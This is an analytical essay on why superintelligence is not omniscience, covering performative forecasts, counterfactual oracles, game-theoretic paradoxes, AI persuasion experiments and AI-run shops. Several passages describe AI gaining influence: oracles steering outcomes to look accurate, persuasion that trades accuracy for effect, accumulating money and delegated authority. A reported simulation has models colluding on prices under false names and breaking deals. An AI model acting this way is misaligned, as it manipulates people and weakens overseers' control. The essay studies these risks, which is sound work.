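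As with the human approval that slows down an AI agent, the steps that a machine can't speed up limit the gain. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, removing all of it makes the project faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Eliminating the time spent thinking would make a project ten times faster only if thinking took up 90% of its time. Designing the Moderna vaccine took 2 of 342 days, and removing those two days would have made the project only about 1.006 times faster. This understates what AI could have done, because people also had to plan trials, organise factories and analyse results. Even so, Amodei's tenfold gain would probably depend on AI reducing the remaining work by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once or making some unnecessary.

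Simple ideas have sometimes greatly reduced what people need to carry out a plan. Doctors once relied on intravenous drips to treat severe dehydration from cholera. They later found that most patients could recover by drinking a measured mixture of clean water, sugar and salt, which relatives could give them at home. This treatment needed far fewer trained staff and much less equipment. A superintelligence might find many more solutions like this, but it could not eliminate every requirement.

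Research can also become harder as a field advances. Genewein and colleagues describe progress as a race between the effort that AI adds and the growing effort that each further advance requires. If the available effort grew by 50% a year and the effort needed for each advance grew by 40%, the pace of progress would roughly double in ten years, since (1.5/1.4)^10 is about 2. If the two rates were swapped, the pace would halve. A small difference in growth rates can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, but Genewein and colleagues warn that such differences will be hard to measure while the change is beginning.

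Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* raises a different objection by separating capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. A system can be very good at a task without having the access or authority to affect much, just as a brilliant adviser with no budget can't build a bridge. The paper argues that people can keep limiting AI's power as its capabilities grow.

Knowing a plan is different from carrying it out, but a capable planner can use a little power to gain more. Someone who starts with £1,000 and doubles it ten times has just over £1 million, and could then hire people or buy equipment. An AI with access to money, or to people willing to act on its advice, might do something similar. But each doubling takes time and needs customers or investors, and rivals may copy the idea or governments may stop it. Whether a capable AI gains power therefore depends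 on what it has access to at the start and how firmly others control the rest.

### What complete knowledge would make possible

Both replies, that a better planner could need fewer resources and could acquire more of them, widen what knowledge can achieve. They do not make every goal feasible. As with the driver choosing a road to the airport, the best chance of achieving a goal G from a situation s is

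V(s) = max P(G | s, do(a)), over every a in A(s)

where A(s) contains every course of action open in that situation, including long ones that involve earning money, learning a skill or asking for help. Even someone who knew everything relevant could only choose the best of these.

For example, imagine two prisoners who know everything. The first prisoner's cell has a keypad on the inside, and the right code opens the door. The prisoner could always have typed that code, so knowing it is enough to escape quickly. The second cell is locked only by a bolt on the outside. If the prisoner has no tools and nobody comes near, knowing everything may not help.

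The corrected conclusion is that someone with complete knowledge and the means to act on it could achieve the most that is feasible from their position. That is a great deal for the prisoner with the keypad, but it may be almost nothing for the prisoner behind the bolt, unless a guard who could draw it is close enough to talk to.

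## When people react to what the system knows

A guard is harder to get past than a keypad, because a guard reacts to what the prisoner says and may guess what the prisoner wants. Anyone who makes forecasts about people, or competes with them, has the same problem. Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of a traffic jam can change the outcome by sending drivers down another road. Someone whose opponent can foresee their every move may be able to exploit that foresight.

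### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone.

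Grunberg and Modigliani answered him in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices. Herbert Simon answered him the same year with a paper on elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public forecast could account for its own effect and still come true.

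Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces p. The forecast is self-consistent if

p = R(p)

which means that it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

For example, suppose an oracle announces each morning what share of drivers will take a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy. If the oracle announces a share p, the share who take the bridge is 0.9 − 0.8p. An announcement of 25% brings 70% of drivers to the bridge, and an announcement of 75% brings only 30%. To forecast correctly, the oracle has to solve p = 0.9 − 0.8p, and the only solution is 50%.

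The 1954 papers proved that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A forecast is correct when it equals the outcome, so the correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of R runs from the left edge to the right edge without breaking or leaving the square, so it must touch that diagonal somewhere.

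This proves that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R exactly, including how far people will believe the announcement. Without that knowledge, the forecaster may never find the right number.

Trial and error sometimes works. If the oracle starts at 25% and then announces each day's result as the next day's forecast, the shares on the bridge are 70%, 34%, 63% and so on. The error shrinks by a fifth each day, to less than three percentage points after ten days. But if each extra point in the forecast kept more than one percentage point of drivers away, the errors would grow instead.

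### Contrary drivers and nervous depositors

Now suppose the drivers react more strongly. If the oracle announces that more than half of them will take the bridge, none of them do, and if it announces half or less, they all do. No announcement can be correct, because the outcome is always 0% or 100%, and forecasting either one produces the other. The 1954 proof does not apply because R jumps at 50%.

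An omniscient oracle would know what would follow each announcement, but it still could not make a correct one. The drivers behave like the program in Turing's proof that does the opposite of whatever another program predicts about it. The oracle could put the right answer in a sealed envelope, or tell someone in another country who will never mention it, but it can't tell the drivers.

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think continuous reactions, without jumps, are so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. The economist J. S. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless forecasts use only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that at least one correct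 forecast exists in most cases where forecasts tend to defeat themselves.

The size of the group probably matters. In a city of a million drivers, people change their minds at different points, so the total changes fairly smoothly even if each driver decides abruptly. But a single person can jump from yes to no. For example, someone determined to prove an oracle wrong could ask "Will I raise my hand in the next minute?" and then do the opposite of what it replied.

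The opposite problem arises when people copy each other. Suppose a bank's depositors withdraw their money only if they hear that many others will. "Nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" would then each come true if the oracle announced it, so its choice of forecast determines whether the bank survives.

Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect from others "hermits" and people who do the same "trackers". He gives traffic jams as an example of a situation with many hermits, and bank runs as an example of one with many trackers. In his model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits and a correct private forecast is possible, then a correct public forecast is possible too, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast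 can be correct even when no private forecast could have been, because the announcement determines what happens.

An oracle that only answers questions can still have power. At the bank, two different forecasts would each come true if announced, so a truthful oracle can choose between two very different futures by choosing which forecast to give. It has no such choice on the bridge with one correct forecast.

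### Accuracy is not enough

A forecaster doesn't need to know R in advance if the same situation keeps recurring. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a program can learn to make forecasts that are right on average, however people react. The program announces forecasts, observes what happens and adjusts its rule. Once it has finished learning, it forecasts with a rule picked at random from those it has used. After n rounds of learning, the average error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the error.

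The result holds even when reactions jump. With the contrary drivers, a program could announce 49% on half of the days, and everyone would take the bridge. On the other days it could announce 51%, and nobody would. Over a year, the average forecast and the average share on the bridge would both be 50%, but each day's forecast would be wrong by about half of all the drivers.

Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of this kind yet explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, students might finish a course with exactly the probability that an oracle tells them. If the oracle gives every student a 50% chance, half of them finish, so the forecast is right on average. But it doesn't help anyone tell which students will finish.

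The oracle could make its predictions more accurate by changing what the students do. If it told them all that they were certain to finish, they all would, and its error would be zero. Telling them all that they were certain to fail would also bring its error to zero. A developer who rewarded the oracle only for accuracy would therefore give it a reason to push students toward either outcome, and no reason to prefer that they finish.

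Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of becoming more accurate "learning" and "steering". A video platform learns when it finds out what a visitor already likes. It steers when it predicts that the visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. They describe a framework, introduced by Perdomo and others in 2020, that treats steering as part of the mathematics of prediction. Earlier theories of machine learning mostly assumed that a model's predictions didn't affect its data.

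### Counterfactual oracles

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way to stop an oracle from choosing answers for their effects. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers as if nobody would read what it wrote. To train it, developers hide a random sample of its answers, perhaps one in a hundred, wait to see what happens, and grade the oracle only on the hidden ones. Since an answer that nobody reads can't influence anyone, the oracle gains nothing by making a self-fulfilling forecast.

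This would work well for the bank. Suppose 2% of depositors would withdraw their money on an ordinary day without a forecast. The oracle would forecast 2%, and publishing that figure would probably keep depositors calm and turn out nearly right. An oracle of this kind would have no incentive to start a run.

It would predict the bridge traffic badly, though. If 80% of drivers would take the bridge without a forecast, the oracle would predict 80%. Once drivers heard this, only 26% would take it (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26). Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions for this reason. When people's reaction to an answer matters, an oracle that predicts what would happen if they never read it is describing a situation they are not in.

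That objection is good if the asker wants to know what will happen, but weaker if they want to know what to prevent. A health ministry that asks how many people will catch a disease often wants to know how many would catch it if nobody acted, so that it can prevent some of those cases. But the oracle's answer wouldn't tell the ministry how people would react to a public warning.

### Oracles that answer with a set

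In Heitzig's own proposal, from June 2026, the answer still affects the outcome, but the oracle no longer chooses which answer to give. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. An answer of 10% would make the chance 10%, and an answer of 90% would make it 90%. An answer of 80% would also be correct, but unstable, because slightly higher expectations would drift up towards 90% and slightly lower ones would drift down towards 10%.

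Heitzig worries that a capable machine could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to pick one of these numbers. It might, for instance, come to favour futures that are easier to predict. So he has it report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people fix in advance. The set C must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

where f(C′) is the chance of success if the founder hears the answer C′, and C′ can be any part of C, including the empty set, which stands for no answer at all. In words, the set contains exactly the results that could follow if she took any part of the answer and acted on it. The oracle must report the smallest set that meets this condition.

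To find the smallest set, a program can start with the chance of success if the oracle says nothing, then add to the set the chance that would result from announcing that number. It keeps adding the chances that would result from announcing every combination of the numbers in the set so far. A smallest set provably exists, even when reactions change abruptly and no single number would be correct. But for the contrary drivers, the set would have to include both 0% and 100%, which would not help anyone choose a road.

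In Heitzig's worked version, the startup has a 40% chance of succeeding if the oracle makes no prediction. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 90%, the optimistic outcome, because expectations that start at 40% drift downwards. A second version of the rule, which must include every number that would be self-consistent on its own, gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

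Heitzig leaves open which version is better. The first could discourage a founder who might have succeeded if everyone had believed in her, and the second tells her little. Either version keeps the machine from influencing her future, but the people who choose the rule still influence it. How to estimate f is also an open problem, because we can only observe how people react to the answer the oracle actually gives. Heitzig suggests that his rule could help with Bengio's Scientist AI, where code outside the Predictor may have to choose among several self-consistent answers.

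### The paradox of omniscience

So far, the people who hear a forecast have not been in conflict with the oracle, but rivals may benefit from knowing that someone can foresee what they will do. The political scientist Steven Brams explored this in *Superior Beings*, a book first published in 1983 about contests between people and a godlike opponent. Brams (2007) describes the work as philosophy, with his own definitions, and not as science.

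His main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each must swerve or drive straight on. The table ranks each driver's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the omniscient driver's rank first.

| | Ordinary driver swerves | Ordinary driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Omniscient driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Omniscient driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

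Suppose that one driver foresees the other's choice perfectly, and that the ordinary driver knows this. The ordinary driver can reason as follows:

1. If I swerve, my opponent will foresee it and go straight, so I will get 2.
2. If I go straight, my opponent will foresee it and swerve to avoid a crash, so I will get 4.
3. So I should go straight.

The omniscient driver foresees this decision, so the best available choice is to swerve, which gives a rank of 2. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. A driver with no foresight might have done better, because the opponent would have had to worry about a crash.

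The paradox arises only if the ordinary driver knows about the foresight and the omniscient driver can't commit first. A secret ability to predict can't change the other driver's plans. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the opponent has to. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) mentions this strategy in a study of simple learning programs that played Chicken against each other. When both programs took account of how the other would learn, the one that expected its opponent to learn faster could make the other yield almost every time. Modelling an opponent can therefore greatly help a player who still has time to influence what the opponent does.

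If both drivers had perfect foresight, there might be no consistent way to play. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) analyses games in which rational players predict each other perfectly, and finds that Chicken has no equilibrium under those assumptions, meaning that whatever the outcome, at least one driver would have had a reason to choose differently.

The paradox is also uncommon in Brams's collection of games. There are 78 games in which two players have two choices each and can rank all four outcomes without ties. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* identifies six of them, about 8%, as vulnerable to the paradox, including Chicken. In two others, the ordinary player can force the omniscient one into a worse outcome but gets only a second-best result. The 8% figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur in life. Disputes in which both sides fear a collision,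 such as military standoffs and strikes, can resemble Chicken.

### Changing the rules of Chicken

Brams solves this by letting the game continue after the first choices. The players then take turns choosing whether to stay where they are or switch, and each can look ahead to where the switching would lead. He defines omnipotence, in one sense, as the ability to keep switching after the opponent has to stop.

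Suppose the omniscient driver has swerved and the ordinary driver has gone straight. Under the new rules, the omniscient driver can steer back into the road. Both drivers now face a crash, so the ordinary driver does better to swerve, which gives the omniscient driver a rank of 4. The ordinary driver could try the same trick, but will run out of moves first.

This is a much narrower power than omnipotence in the usual sense. A driver who could bring about anything possible could lift the other car off the road. Open's *Playing with God*, a review of one of Brams's later books, notes that Brams openly treats the superior being's powers as limited. Even with several such powers, the superior being often gains nothing. Of the 57 games in which the players disagree about which outcome is best, Brams counts 31 in which none of the powers he studied is effective.

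The philosopher Jeff Jordan thinks Brams has not solved the original problem. In *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), he argues that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games", the standard kind in which each player chooses once without knowing what the other has chosen. He adds that other divine qualities can also be a disadvantage in these games. But he finds that omniscience can help, too. Two people who each try to do what is best for the other can end up with a result that is worse for both, and an omniscient player would always avoid this.

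Jordan is right that letting players move again creates a new game. Whether that new game is the relevant one depends on the conflict. A head-on collision happens once, but two countries in a trade dispute can raise and lower their tariffs for years.

For a real AI, the paradox is probably weaker than for a god, because it requires almost perfect foresight. Suppose the ordinary driver gets 4 points for going straight while the AI swerves, 3 if both swerve, and 2 for swerving while the AI goes straight, but loses 100 in a crash. The AI predicts the driver's choice correctly with probability q and always acts on its prediction. Going straight is then worth 4q − 100(1 − q) on average, and swerving is worth 2q + 3(1 − q). Going straight is better only if q is greater than 103/105, or about 98%. An opponent who thinks the AI predicts correctly 90% of the time should swerve.

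An AI would also have options that an omniscient being lacks. It could choose not to predict its opponent, or let the opponent check that it had switched off its prediction software. It could commit first by handing the decision to a simple program that always drives straight on. It could also act less predictably. Crisman (2016), in *Game Theory Meets the Bible*, recounts Brams's analysis of a player who detects the opponent's choice only some of the time. In some games, that player should occasionally ignore its prediction, even at the risk of seeming capricious.

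### Ismail's impossibility theorem

In Brams's paradox, a player is worse off because the opponent knows the player has foresight. An AI could also be worse off because people can foresee what it will do. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the economist Ismail (2022) builds on this possibility to prove that, under three assumptions, a superhuman general AI cannot exist.

Under his strict definition, a "superhuman" AI must outperform a representative human in at least one two-player game and never do worse than that human in any. Experts must also never judge its play to be below the human average. In these games, as in chess, players take turns and can see every earlier move.

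The proof uses the centipede game, in which the total prize grows each time a player lets the game go on. In one version, two players alternate for up to ten turns. Whoever stops the game on turn t gets t + 1 pounds and the other player gets t − 1. If nobody stops, the player who moves last gets £10 and the other gets £12. A player who cares only about money will stop on turn 10, since £11 is more than £10. The opponent foresees this and does better to stop on turn 9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, which implies that the first player should stop at once, take £2 and leave the other with nothing.

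In experiments with long games of this type, people overwhelmingly let the game continue at first, and they earn much more as a result. Ismail's argument then gives the AI two options:

- If it nearly always stops at the first opportunity, it earns less than ordinary people do, so its play is below average.
- If it is willing to continue, a human who knows its strategy can stop just before it does. For example, if the AI plans to stop on turn 8, the human stops on turn 7 and gets £8, while the AI gets £6.

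The AI fails to meet the definition either way. Ismail accepts that the proof would fail without any one of his three assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means | Is it plausible for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The human can read and copy the AI's source code at any point in the game, and so knows its strategy. | Not for models that companies keep secret. Someone with a copy of an AI could run it to see what it does, but just reading the billions of numbers inside it would reveal little. |
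| Rationality | The human always chooses the best reply to the AI's strategy. | It is plausible in a short centipede game. In chess, people can't find the best replies to a strong program without help from another program. |
| Freedom of the Mind | The AI can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict the human's choices, even as probabilities. | An AI doesn't need to copy a brain to estimate what someone will probably do. It can learn from that person's past choices, or from other people's. |

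Ismail recommends that governments strictly regulate the digital copying of human brains, ban AI from accessing them, and make AI research widely available. These measures would make his assumptions more realistic, though open research would also help people who want to misuse AI.

Even if all three assumptions held, we would learn little from the theorem about how powerful AI could become. One defeat in one game disqualifies a machine under Ismail's definition, while Bostrom's requires superiority only in virtually all domains. A superintelligence could cure diseases and still lose to someone who had read its plans, just as an excellent poker player would lose to someone who could see their cards. The AI in the example also does quite well, getting £6, which is less than its opponent gets but more than either player would get if the first player stopped at once.

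### When rivals consult the same oracle

Two rivals could also have access to the same machine. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) imagine a treasure hidden in one of two equally likely places. A defender and an attacker each search one place, and they share the treasure if they both find it. Without advice, each can get half of it on average.

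If an oracle tells only the defender where to look, the defender always finds the treasure. When the attacker also guesses the right place, which happens half the time, they split it, so the defender gets three quarters on average. If the oracle tells both players, both go to the right place and get half each. Neither is better off than without the advice, even though it is perfectly accurate.

Mattsson and colleagues prove a more general result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In nearly all such games, knowing the defender's best strategy makes it much easier to calculate the attacker's. So if an AI gives both sides the same advice, and that advice always lets the defender find the best defence, an attacker at least as good at calculating as the defender can always find the best attack. The AI could avoid this if it knew who was asking. In some games it could also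 help the defender but not the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows.

People usually make the four-step inference with one asker in mind. Its conclusion, step 4, is that whoever asks a superintelligence can bring about anything, but this can't be true of two people who want incompatible things. If both candidates in an election ask the same oracle how to win, it can't give each of them a plan that is certain to succeed.

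## How AI can gain influence without knowing everything

A candidate in an election could gain a lot from software that talks to a million voters in one evening. The software would need to write quickly, run in many copies and have permission to send messages, but it wouldn't need to know anything remarkable. Describing superintelligence as omniscient exaggerates what it could know. The description also suggests one machine that waits for questions, so it leaves out speed, copying and permission to act, and understates what a much less knowledgeable AI could do with them.

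### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. All six grow as computers become faster or more plentiful.

| Advantage | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. |
| Fast thinking | More computing power lets an AI think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once. |
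| Large memory | An AI can keep far more in mind than a person can, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet. |
| Freedom from particular hardware | An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running. |
| Exact copying | People can copy an AI along with its memories, and can start, pause or restore copies whenever they need them. |
| Shared learning | One copy's experience can help to train the others. |

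Of these advantages, only the large memory mainly affects how much a machine knows. The others affect how much work it can do. A call centre loses its best employee's skill when she leaves, but a company could start ten thousand copies of its best AI agent on the day of a product recall and stop most of them the next morning.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3, which multiply to about 11. If this growth lasted ten years, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive.

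A more cautious calculation leaves out the growth in spending. The cost of a given piece of AI work would then fall by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, even if AI became no more capable than it is now. But the trends could end sooner, and more advanced models may need much more computing power. Cheap older models would also be little help in contests such as cyber defence, where an opponent may be using the newest ones.

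Digital minds have disadvantages too. Analogue hardware, such as a brain, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they communicate so slowly, and that machines may never need to develop them. Shared learning also has limits, since a copy that only studies a recording of another's actions may not be able to tell what caused what.

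### Outdoing people is enough

Nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, and the best chess programs don't know either. They beat every human anyway. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the program Stockfish a rating of 3,545 and the leading human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2,839. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is higher by D points should on average score

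1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 706 points, Stockfish should score about 0.98. This is only a rough estimate, because people and programs mostly play in separate competitions.

To win, a competitor usually needs only a move better than any its opponents can find in time, not the best possible move. AI can also do useful work by improving on what people already do. A hospital, for example, would gain from a machine that read scans slightly better than its radiologists, even if the machine still missed some tumours.

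The Understanding AI essay objects that the world is not a chess game, because chess players start with equal forces, while people start with nearly all the world's money, land, factories and legal authority. An AI better than people at every mental task could still lose to them if it had no access to these. How much influence AI gains therefore depends partly on whether it can get people to share what they have.

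### Persuasion

An AI that lacks money or equipment is like a prisoner behind a bolted door who can escape only by talking to a guard, so its ability to persuade people matters a great deal.

The largest experiments on this ability appeared in *Science* in 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), discussed it with an AI by text for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again. The AI argued for one side of one of 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that no AI had tried to persuade.

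The versions of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. With the most effective models and methods combined, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Having personal information about a participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, made models less than half a point more persuasive on average. Models were most persuasive when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

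Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The first model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles the loop that turns an oracle into an agent. The method made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, one of the most advanced models of 2024. Larger models were also more persuasive when their training was otherwise the same, but ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points.

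Hackenburg and colleagues then used an AI system to check 466,769 of the claims the models had made, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

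When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, not the way the models won people over. Training some of the models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but had no clear effect on how many people they convinced.

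A model's influence can therefore grow without its answers becoming more accurate. Making a model more persuasive could even make it less accurate, and improving its accuracy might not make it any more persuasive.

People may be harder to move on elections than on single policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The shift was smaller than in the UK experiments, though the issues, voters and methods were different.

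### Contests with expert persuaders

The *Science* experiments compared AI models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
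| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising company | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by about four points.

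The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The researchers limited length and speed together, so nobody can tell from this experiment which mattered more.

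This is strong evidence against picturing AI's power as a store of correct answers. The AI needed a good memory to produce 37 claims, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

AI could also persuade people to give money, at least in small amounts. In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

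Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Repeated contact might make up for the fading, but people may also learn to resist. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a study in which participants became less and less persuaded by an AI as the experiment went on.

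A persuader also has to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes. Few strangers would spend that long responding to an unexpected message. Websites and phone companies can also block automated accounts. For mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

If rival campaigns used the same AI, its maker could gain power over both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could influence an election's result by deciding which positions its models will argue for. It could do this without knowing who would win.

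### Earning and spending money

Money can buy much of what a plan requires, including help from people who haven't been persuaded to support it. To test whether an AI could earn money, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison recounts in *Project Vend* that Claude's instructions described it as the machine's owner and told it to make a profit. It could search the web, take notes, message customers and set prices.

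Anthropic's AI-run store lost money at first. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Better models and software made the project profitable in its second phase, when it also expanded to New York and London, but people could still manipulate it. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses from such trials in offices and newsrooms at more than $1,000. The models running these shops were easy to persuade, even as other AI models were changing people's minds in experiments.

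Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs' experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its average final bank balance over five attempts. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competitive version in which three models ran rival machines and could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

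None of these models could predict exactly what customers would buy, but they could order stock, see what sold and change the next order, as any shopkeeper does. The sums are tiny, and a profitable kiosk is weak evidence that AI could run a large company. But if an AI learned to run one shop well, its owners could put copies of it in charge of many others.

### Software and delegated authority

AI may be able to turn thinking into results most directly in software. A program takes effect as soon as someone runs it, without most of the physical delays that held up the Covid-19 vaccines, and a machine can often test its own work. Genewein and colleagues give two examples from 2026. Developers used AI to translate a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating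 system and drafted repairs for them. The ability to find flaws can also help attackers, who may need only one unrepaired flaw rather than knowledge of them all.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all of their coding to AI. He adds that AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and so speeds up work on the next generation of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells these systems, so he has an interest in describing them as capable, but he is also well placed to know how his staff work.

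An engineer who hands over coding to an AI usually also gives it some access, such as permission to change files or run programs. The AI can then have influence without persuading anyone at the moment it acts. The vending machine's AI could set a price because its owners had already given it that authority. In a larger organisation, a manager might at first approve every order an AI proposes, then only those above £1,000, and eventually just read a monthly summary. Each change would save time, and none would require a more intelligent AI.

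There is less public evidence about this kind of authority than about persuasion, because few companies publish what they allow their AI systems to do. People can take back authority they have given, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power implies. But this becomes expensive if the employees who used to do the work have left, or if competitors work faster because they still use AI.

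### Other ways to describe advanced AI

Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything on a computer that a remote worker can. Millions of copies would think and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei writes that such an AI "does not just passively answer questions" but carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks. To show why this could be dangerous, he asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world.

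Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" covers most of what the omniscience framing leaves out. It also suggests limits, since a country of brilliant people would still disagree about physics and have to wait for experiments, and Amodei's definition mentions delays from the physical world. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, unlike the people of a real country. "Geniuses" also suggests that the machines would be good at everything a clever person finds easy, which may not be true of an intelligence unlike ours. And describing them as a separate country obscures how many copies would work inside other people's companies, with access to their accounts and files.

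A commenter in an online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay proposed a more extreme case: it should eventually be possible to build an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed. They would do as much thinking as 10^15 people at normal speed, or about 125,000 times the world's population. The commenter argued that such an AI would be far above us without being omniscient, so we learn little about how far AI could surpass people by proving that omniscience is impossible.

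That argument is sound, and it needs only abilities that people already have. But it is less helpful as a description of what intelligence alone can do, because the commenter also gave the AI trillions of remote-controlled robot bodies, which would make anyone powerful. It also assumes that there would be enough energy and computers to run so many minds, and that the minds would cooperate far better than large groups of people usually do.

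Another participant described intelligence as acting to make intended outcomes more likely. On this view, a superintelligence would be extremely good at steering events, and prediction would be only one of its tools. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather, and the fast controls in a fusion reactor steer a gas whose behavior nobody can predict for long. The description also covers an oracle that chooses its forecasts for their effects, a possibility that people who think of oracles as passive might overlook.

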